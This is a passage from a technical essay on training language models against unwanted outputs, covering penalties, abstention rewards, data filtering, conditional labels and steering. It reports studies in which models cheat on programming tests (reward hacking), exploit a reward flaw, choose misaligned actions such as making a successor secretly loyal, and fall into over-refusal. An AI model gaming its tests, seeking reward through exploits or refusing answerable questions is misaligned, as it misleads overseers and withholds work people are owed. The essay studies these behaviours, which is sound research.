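I think the theory therefore makes a good case for labelled mistakes but a weak one for penalties, because a developer could train a detector on labelled mistakes and discard whatever it flags, without giving any answer a negative weight. The proofs also allow the learner unlimited time and computation, so they don't show how much labelled mistakes help in a training run of realistic length.

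### Whether imitation teaches a model to invent

Goldberg puts more weight on Schulman's argument. In Schulman's example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a model is trained to give the correct answer, "Solo", when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has already learned this fact, the training teaches it to answer from what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may just memorise the answer, which does no harm, but it may also pick up the more general habit of answering confidently when it lacks the facts. The people who write the examples don't know which facts the model has learned, so they can't avoid such cases. Goldberg adds that training a smaller model on ChatGPT's answers has the same problem, because the two models have learned different facts.

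One remedy is to include examples where the answer is "I don't know". Schulman agreed that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty, but argued that learning when to do so requires RL.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in *TruthRL*. To find out what a model knew, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. They replaced the training answer with "I don't know" wherever none of the samples was right, then ran ordinary SFT on the full set. They compared this with two versions of GRPO and with rejection sampling on the model's own reasoning, which kept answers ending in "I don't know" for questions the model couldn't answer. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four question-answering tests, without access to documents. The last column is the remainder.

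| Training | False | Right | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" examples | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| Rejection sampling with "I don't know" | 56.8% | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| RL: right +1, everything else −1 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| RL: right +1, "I don't know" 0, false −1 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

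SFT on correct answers made the model give more false answers, as expected from Schulman's argument. Adding "I don't know" examples greatly reduced false answers, but the model also lost more than a third of its right ones. The RL model with three reward levels declined about as many questions and kept nearly all of its right answers, so it was much better at choosing which questions to decline. On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT with "I don't know" examples gave slightly fewer false answers than this kind of RL (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

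A penalty on false answers wasn't enough. The RL run with two reward levels included this penalty, but its model never declined a question. Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". With two levels, both score −1, so both advantages are zero. With three levels, they score −1 and 0 respectively, so their advantages are −1 and +1. The reward needs to rank "I don't know" above a false answer and below a right one.

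RL can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-level rewards can drive a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only false answers and refusals, so refusals keep getting the highest reward. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, learning stops. Goldberg foresaw that a model might instead never say "I don't know", so RL would have no such answer to reward. Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase with some SFT before continuing with RL.

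Readers of Goldberg's post raised contrary evidence from OpenAI's InstructGPT study, in which the SFT model made things up less than the model OpenAI later trained with RL. One reader replied that this was true only at the largest size. The result may be due to the reward, which was based on people's preferences, since Schulman acknowledged that such rewards favour what sounds convincing. RL can teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know only if a confident falsehood earns less reward than an honest refusal.

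"I don't know" examples can therefore achieve much of the effect of negative training signals, though less precisely. To make them, Wei and colleagues also had to grade the model's own answers, so the developer had to find out where the model was wrong with either method.

### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from its wrong answers alone. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In one run they trained the model only on the correct answers, each with a weight of +1, and in another only on the wrong answers, each with a weight of −1.

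They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k for a large $k$ shows whether the model can still find a solution somewhere in its range. To reduce noise, they drew $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

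$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of eight answers are right, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is 79%. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
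| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 95.5% |

Training on wrong answers alone came within a point of GRPO on the first attempt and showed no loss at 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone also improved the first attempt, but the model produced a narrower range of solutions. Zhu and colleagues report that this model fell below the untrained model beyond $k = 8$ attempts, though on MATH it was already behind at $k = 4$.

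The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its optional long reasoning switched off. Learning only from mistakes brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while learning only from correct answers gave no improvement.

Their explanation starts from what a single update does to each token. If a wrong answer contains token $y$, with probability $\pi_y$, the update pushes that token's logit by $-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ and the logit of every other token $v$ by $+\pi_v\pi_y$. If the answer is correct, the signs reverse. Suppose the right number is 7 and the model can write it as a digit or a word:

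| Token | Probability | Push when "6" is penalised | Push when "7" is rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | −0.250 | −0.150 |
| 7 | 30% | +0.150 | +0.210 |
| seven | 15% | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| goblin | 5% | +0.025 | −0.015 |

Penalising "6" pushes up both correct tokens, "7" and "seven", and pushes up "goblin" least. Rewarding "7" pushes down "seven", although "seven" is also correct. A penalty also has little effect on a token the model is almost certain of, because $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that this protects ordinary grammar that appears in a wrong answer. In their training code, the loss divides by the token's probability at sampling time, which removes the factor $\pi_y$. Rare wrong tokens therefore get a stronger push than the formula gives, but the pushes within one update keep the same proportions.

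The weights for right and wrong answers were 1 and 0 in one run and 0 and −1 in the other. These differ only by a constant, so the average on-policy update should be the same. The difference in results must therefore come from things that the average leaves out, such as having only eight answers per problem and making several updates on each batch. Rewarding the one correct solution that the model happened to sample makes other correct solutions less likely to be sampled next time, which probably accounts for much of the lost variety. The advantage of negative weights could therefore shrink with more answers per problem, which the experiment didn't test.

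Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy declined noticeably when they trained on mistakes alone for hundreds of updates. Including correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this, and also gave the best or joint-best results on MATH for up to 64 attempts. So even their own evidence favours combining penalties with a small amount of reward for correct answers.

### Checks that can only reject

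The MATH experiments relied on an answer key. In many tasks a developer has only partial checks, which can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, argue that a developer in this position should train the model on the answers that the checks reject and not trust the ones that pass.

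The programming experiments used the few public tests published with each problem as the check. CodeContests, for example, had an average of 1.9 public tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full set. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the model and the set of problems. Ordinary RL rewards the wrong programs that pass along with the correct ones.

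Xu and colleagues propose Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which penalises rejected answers and never directly rewards the rest. It multiplies the penalties by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each of the 12 rejected ones starts with a weight of −0.25. If none passes, the weight is zero, because the model has produced no better answer for the probability to move to. NOPO's loss also weakens the penalty once an answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. At the first update, rejected answers get the same weights as they would under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

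The main measure was Pass@16, averaged over three programming sets, a set of logic puzzles and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% untrained, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. These models trained on the test problems, though only with the partial checks, so the transfer results are more informative. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5% on three other programming sets with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training.

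GRPO was still better when the model had only one attempt. Its Pass@1 on CodeContests was 37.2%, against 26.9% for NOPO and 25.0% for the untrained model. NOPO did better only with repeated attempts. Xu and colleagues also had to stop the runs dominated by penalties before the model's outputs became too random, and they evaluated the last version saved before that point.

NOPO depends on a check that catches a good share of the mistakes. For the olympiad problems, the model checked its own answers for errors. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 9% to 13% of all wrong answers, and NOPO did about as well as GRPO.

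NOPO also does not penalise a cheat that passes the check. In the earlier example with three possible answers, penalising only the honest wrong answer gives the cheat's logit an expected push of +0.10, the same as in ordinary training. NOPO did somewhat better in practice than this suggests. After training on CodeContests, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO but rose with GRPO. NOPO may have reduced it because wrong programs resemble each other, so penalising those that fail also makes some of those that pass less likely.

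### When the model lacks a good alternative

A sceptic could accept these results but reply that the models already had good answers to fall back on. Qwen3-4B, for example, already scored 94.5% on MATH with its long reasoning switched on, so the penalties mostly recovered an ability it had. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the method as refining existing knowledge, and they tested only Qwen models.

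Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three kinds of model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning in its original training, improved with correct answers alone or wrong answers alone, and improved more with both. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training, learned to guess the result without working it out when trained only on correct answers. With only wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability away from its likely tokens. The third model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and training on either kind of answer alone made it worse.

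Tang and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works only for certain models. Their runs lasted 300 steps with 16 updates per step, and Zhu and colleagues had already seen a decline after hundreds of updates, so some of the damage may come from training for too long. But the objection seems largely right to me, because a penalty works best when the next most likely output is a good one. A verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins, should be a favourable case, since the model can usually write the same sentence without it. A false answer to a question the model can't answer is a less favourable case, unless the model already says "I don't know" sometimes.

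The choice of mistakes also matters. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing solutions that end in the wrong answer. They paired these with correct solutions and used DPO on three models already trained with RL. On average, the convincing mistakes improved all three models, while ordinary wrong answers made all three worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 11.0% after RL. It rose to 14.7% with convincing mistakes and fell to 10.7% with ordinary ones.

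A plausible explanation is that a convincing mistake shares most of its features with a correct solution, so the difference between the two isolates the error. But the overall gains were small, at 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points across seven tests, and some scores fell. Di and colleagues also gave the model a correct solution alongside every mistake, so their result helps developers choose which mistakes to penalise but doesn't support training on mistakes alone.

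## The case that leaving bad examples out is enough

If penalties work best when the model already has a good alternative, a developer could train on that alternative and never show the model the bad output. The strongest argument for this is that, mathematically, SFT can make an unwanted output less likely without any negative weights.

SFT is a form of maximum-likelihood training, which means that it looks for the parameters that make the training examples most probable. Take a single prompt. Let $q_v$ be the share of training examples that continue it with token $v$, and let $\pi_v$ be the model's probability for that token. The average loss is

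$$-\sum_v q_v \log \pi_v = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

$H(q)$, the entropy of the examples, measures how varied they are and doesn't depend on the model. The other term, the KL divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the examples and positive otherwise. If no example continues with "goblin", the loss keeps falling as the model's probability of "goblin" approaches zero. Given enough examples and a model flexible enough to fit them, the model should stop producing the word after that prompt.

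Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples also pushes down the logits of tokens that the examples leave out. The average push on a token's logit is $q_v - \pi_v$, where $q_v$ is the token's probability in the examples and $\pi_v$ is its probability under the model. For a token that never appears, this is $-\pi_v$. If the model gives "goblin" a probability of 10%, each example pushes its logit by −0.10. An on-policy penalty with a weight of −1 pushes it by only −0.09 on average, because the model has to sample the word before the trainer can penalise it. On prompts that the examples cover, SFT on good examples therefore does about as much as an on-policy penalty. Other kinds of omission can be weaker. For example, dropping flagged answers from a GRPO batch can leave no expected push on them.

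Training a model to match a target distribution $q$ with a cross-entropy loss sets a floor, because the loss can't fall below $H(q)$, the entropy of $q$. A plain penalty on stored answers has no such floor. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that such a penalty can outweigh the ordinary training alongside it. When they penalised the bad tokens in a model's answers and trained normally on the rest, repeated words became 17 times as common on one dataset and 38 times as common on another.

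### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to the end point of training, but real training stops earlier. Suppose the model can continue a sentence only with "error" or "goblin", gives "goblin" a 10% probability, and trains on examples that always say "error". With a step size of 1 and separate logits, it takes about 45 steps to bring "goblin" down to 1% and another 450 to reach 0.1%, because the gradient shrinks as the probability falls. Penalising a stored "goblin" answer would bring the probability below 1% in two steps, whereas an on-policy penalty would slow down much as training on good examples does.

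The argument also doesn't account for prompts that the examples don't cover. *Filtering vs finetuning*, a 2021 blog post, makes this point about racist text. Even if a developer removes every racist document from the training data, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist claim. The model's response then depends on how it generalises from other essays and similar claims. The post argues that filtering leaves open how the model should respond to such a request, and predicts that filtering will work less well as models get better at generalising.

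Finally, SFT usually starts with a model that has already learned habits from an enormous body of text. A few thousand clean examples have to counteract those habits, and they affect the model's behaviour only on prompts similar to their own. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering the earlier text too.

### Filtering before the model has learned anything

Filtering at this stage, known as pretraining, has worked best for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without biology text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, 8.42% of the total. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of this knowledge, in a version that made guessing harder, and their performance on unrelated tests didn't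 suffer.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much training as models given safeguards only after pretraining withstood. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid those later safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge. The filtered models could still use a dangerous fact if the prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

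*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a smaller effect. Filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. One classifier did best on artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge compared with no filtering, perhaps because real documents didn't resemble the artificial ones.

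Zhang and colleagues note that usually only parts of a bad document are bad, so filtering out the whole document also makes the harmless language around those parts rarer. They cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly text that mentions minority groups.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more of the knowledge a model should keep. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. It also removed more medical knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the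 computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Document filters can miss a lot because otherwise harmless documents can contain bits of unwanted material that a model can learn from. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. When their own filter was accurate, a small increase in labelling errors made it much less effective. A more aggressive filter could compensate, but only by discarding more good text.

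Filtering worked better on larger models, at least between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, contrary to the prediction in *Filtering vs finetuning*. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse if much larger models can learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses. The prediction was also about conduct, such as writing a racist essay, which doesn't require rare facts.

Companies already filter hazardous knowledge out of training data. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material before pretraining an open-weight model, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related material from both the text and the RL tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according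 to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, and the previous model scored lower than both. The drop may be modest because hacking draws mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

### Filtering for conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its data. They doubt it works for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can show these without any specific knowledge.

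In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so many stories and papers about AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, they removed most of the text about AI by dropping 9.30% of the pretraining data. They asked each model to choose between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The held-out questions came from textbooks for which nobody had written extra training documents.

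| Pretraining data | Main questions | Held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but the filtered model still chose the misaligned action in nearly a third of the main questions, even though its training data contained almost nothing about AI. This fits the limit on the maximum-likelihood argument. Removing documents left the model with few examples of what an AI system should do in these situations, so its answers had to come from elsewhere. Adding good examples, only about 1% of the data, covered those situations directly. The filter also removed favourable text about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out bad examples.

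Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same fine-tuning afterwards narrowed the 14-point gap between them to 4–10 points on the main questions, depending on the instructions in the prompt. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of how it would act in practice. Still, developers who want good conduct seem to gain more from covering the relevant situations in the training data than from removing bad examples.

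### Honest answers that taught cheating

A filter can also let through an example that looks clean but still teaches the behaviour. In 2025, researchers demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it programming problems together with the tests its code had to pass, one of which was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing code to fit the wrong one. With this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time.

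The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on its own honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained only on cheats, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that model was trained with the instruction still in place. Training on honest answers did reduce cheating when the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training.

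The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The final code was honest, but training also reinforced the thinking that leads to cheating. The effect depended on how much the model already cheated. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot before training. All three models still cheated more than they did after ordinary training on honest answers.

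A reader suggested that the filter had selected the wrong problems. On problems where cheating is awkward, the model gets little closer to cheating than talking about the tests. If the filter removes the problems where cheating comes naturally, the examples that talk about the tests remain, and they push the model towards cheating overall. The researchers replied that sampling ten answers usually gave them an honest one even for problems with high rates of cheating. This weakens the objection, because a model that cheats on a problem 80% of the time still has an 89% chance of giving at least one honest answer in ten. But the selected answers could still differ in how the model reasoned. Training on the code without the reasoning would help to show whether the reasoning was responsible, but the researchers didn't report such a test.

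They don't think this mechanism explains why commercial models cheat. The set-up is also artificial, since few developers would ask for cheating and then hide the request. But the experiment does show that a perfect detector of bad answers isn't necessarily a perfect detector of examples that teach bad behaviour.

### When removing the examples doesn't remove the habit

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested a more ordinary version of the problem. A developer notices a habit after SFT, looks for the examples that caused it, removes them and trains again. They tried several ways of finding the responsible examples:

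- A judge model read each document and scored how likely it was to encourage the habit.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier, scored the model's internal activity as it processed the document.
- An activation method compared how SFT had changed that activity on the document with how it had changed it on prompts that bring out the habit.
- EK-FAC, the most elaborate method, used gradients to estimate each document's influence on the habit.

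Training a model on narrowly bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee first tested a case where they knew the cause, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked as most responsible for the bad behaviour and trained a new model on the rest.

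| Method of removal | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

When the judge model removed nearly all the risky advice, the misaligned answers disappeared. The probe missed almost a quarter of the bad documents and still did well, so a filter doesn't have to be perfect. But it does have to remove the right documents, since EK-FAC caught more of the risky advice than the activation method and reduced misalignment much less.

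Rosser and Lee then applied these methods to OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They chose seven behaviours that became more common after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of documents in one run and 25% in another, and compared each result with removing the same number at random.

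For most habits, the targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. One probe seemed to succeed in reducing references to ethical theories, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

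The judge may not have ranked the literal examples highest, because it was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference. But in a test that didn't depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the maximum-likelihood argument, since the examples now had plain text wherever there had been bold.

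They also trained the model on coding problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, although bold formatting and reassurance about feelings were weaker. Refusal, the one habit that filtering clearly reduced, didn't increase at all. It came back when they supplemented the coding data with the documents that the judge and the probe had most strongly linked to refusal.

### Two explanations for the failure

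Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that SFT teaches these habits through slight influences spread over so many documents that no small group is responsible. The other is that the model had already learned them as part of how an assistant behaves, and SFT only elicited that behaviour. In that case, almost any examples of an assistant answering questions would elicit it, including answers to coding problems.

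Rosser and Lee favour the second explanation for OLMo-3. Between general pretraining and SFT, the model goes through mid-training on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. Some of this material overlaps with the later SFT data. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the single word "Okay", its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on most of the habits, and matched it on some. Refusal again didn't increase.

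Filtering worked somewhat better when training started from the model before mid-training, especially for reassurance about feelings. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced the assistant-like habits less fully from that starting point. Both results make sense if the model learns much of what an assistant is like during mid-training. Even so, filtering was still less effective than the researchers had expected.

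The experiment was small, and its failures may not carry over to full-scale training. Rosser and Lee used about 25,000 documents, 1% of the SFT dataset, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. Weaker assistants also tended to score lower on the habits, so a fall in a habit could mean only that training had gone badly. With so little training, even leaving out every bad example might not have had time to change the model's existing habits. The clean examples could have more effect in a full run, but that would be expensive, and retraining was already the project's largest cost.

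The case for omission therefore depends on whether identifiable examples taught the behaviour or training drew out something already there. The risky financial advice and the biology text clearly taught the behaviour, and removing them worked. A verbal tic such as "goblin" is easy to find in the data, but so was bold formatting, so being easy to find doesn't guarantee that filtering will work. Before building a filter, a developer could train the same starting model on an unrelated subject. If the habit still appears, it probably comes from earlier training, and the developer will have to filter earlier data or train against the habit directly. If it doesn't appear, filtering is more promising, though still not certain to work. For example, reassurance about feelings was weaker after training on code, which suggested that SFT had taught it, but none of the methods could find the documents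 responsible.

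## The case for learning the unwanted output separately

A developer who can't find every bad example, or doesn't want to lose what the examples teach, can leave them in the training data and let the model learn the behaviour. The developer ties the behaviour to something that will be absent when people use the model, such as a label on the text, an instruction in the prompt or a removable set of parameters.

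People who favour this approach think omission leaves a model ignorant of what it should avoid. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. They object to penalties because a model may have to learn something about an output to make it unlikely, and that knowledge can stay in the parameters.

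### What a penalty can leave behind

Suppose a model finds a security flaw in its developer's code and exploits it to get a higher reward. The developer gives that answer the lowest possible reward so that the model won't use the flaw again. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether this penalty might lead the model to memorise the flaw and later reproduce it elsewhere.

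Roger used random passwords, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. Each was 16 tokens long, with 26 possible tokens at each position. The model was Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters, and its training had three stages:

1. Roger trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. Roger used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords very unlikely after "regular". Each appeared 60 times as the rejected answer, against a random password as the chosen one.
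3. Roger trained the model to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the DPO penalties.

The remaining 5% of the passwords appeared only as rejected answers. After "reverse", the model still gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3% over eight runs, which is 13% above the chance level of 1 in 26 (about 3.8%). Over 16 tokens, this made the model about seven times as likely as a random guess to produce a whole password. But a random guess succeeds about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ attempts, so the model was still extremely unlikely to produce one.

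After being trained to reproduce some of the penalised passwords, the model also learned to reproduce others it had seen only in penalised examples. The effect was statistically clear, although Roger measured it at its peak in the third stage. To produce it, Roger had to use the two prefixes and freeze half of the network during the second stage. It appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out of the "reverse" training.

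So the result is more an existence proof than a warning about ordinary training. It matters most when the penalised text contains a secret. A model that has learned not to write "goblin" has memorised nothing sensitive, but one that has learned not to write a password or software exploit may have. Roger points out that someone with access to a model's logits might find such a secret by looking for tokens with unusually low scores.

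*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a confusion between two aims. Removal means eliminating particular data's influence on a model's parameters, which a developer can do by retraining from scratch without the data. Suppression means making particular content less likely to appear in the model's outputs. Penalties are meant to suppress content, and a suppressed phone number may still be in the parameters.

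Removing data from the training set doesn't guarantee suppression either. A model that has never seen a particular phone number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw him, perhaps because it has seen photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would probably work, but would also remove a great deal that the developer wanted to keep.

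Bogen and colleagues also note that a filter can't block pictures of Spiderman unless it can recognise them, so some part of the system has to learn what he looks like. This is an argument for deliberately teaching the model that knowledge and controlling when the model uses it.

### Labelling bad text

Conditional training does this with labels. A scoring program rates each sentence in the training data, and the trainer puts a "good" label before sentences that score above some threshold and a "bad" label before the others. The model then trains on all of the text in the usual way. In use, the developer starts every output with the "good" label, so the model samples from

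$$\pi_\theta(\text{text} \mid \text{good})$$

This training gives every sentence a positive weight, including the bad ones. It makes bad sentences more likely, but mainly after the "bad" label, which the developer never supplies when using the model.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with four other ways of using the same scores: filtering, the unlikelihood loss, which penalises the tokens of bad sentences, and two offline RL methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Both RL methods multiply the update for each piece of text by an exponential function of its score, so bad text gets a small weight but never a negative one.

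The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they were trained to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information, and to follow a style guide for Python code. A classifier scored the toxicity of their outputs from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training.

Filtering beat conditional training on Python style and was close behind on toxicity and personal information. But on personal information and Python style, it damaged the model's general predictions more than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the model's predictions with those of the much larger GPT-3. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity a lot but had only a slight effect on the other two problems. The two offline RL methods barely improved on ordinary training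 and made the models less capable.

Labels worked best when used from the start of training. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway. The researchers also had another model search for prompts that would bring out the bad behaviour. Conditional training held up much better than ordinary training, but its scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of searching.

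These models are very small by current standards, so the ranking of methods may not hold today, but the idea is still in use. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, released the same year, had good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning token at random points in unsafe passages. When the model is in use, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the token likely. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels text by source instead of quality. Starting an output with Wikipedia's address made it less toxic, and the effect was larger in a model trained with source labels than in one trained without them.

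### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues used no labels. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then used steering, in which a simple classifier finds the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text. The developer shifts the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes.

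The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% toxic data. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
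| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic data made the model worse, as expected. With steering, the model trained on toxic data was less toxic than the one trained without it, at every steering strength. Its general ability fell only a little under weak steering but a lot under strong steering. The benefit was greatest at 10% toxic data and shrank beyond that.

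The proposed explanation is that a model can represent only a limited number of separate directions. If it has rarely seen toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with its representations of other things, and steering against toxicity disturbs them too. More toxic text gives the concept a more distinct direction. The direct evidence is modest, since classifiers trained on the model's internal activity became only about one percentage point more accurate on average. But the toxic text helped DPO as well as steering. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% toxic data. After SFT, the difference was less than two points.

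This is a reasonable argument against filtering toxic text, which a model may need to recognise. It is harder to apply to the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, because the developer wants the model not to learn it. A developer who adds toxic text also depends on the later treatment, since without it users get a more toxic model.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

In October 2025, two teams published papers on inoculation prompting, which uses an ordinary instruction as the label. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the flawed answers, and then leaves the request out when people use the model.

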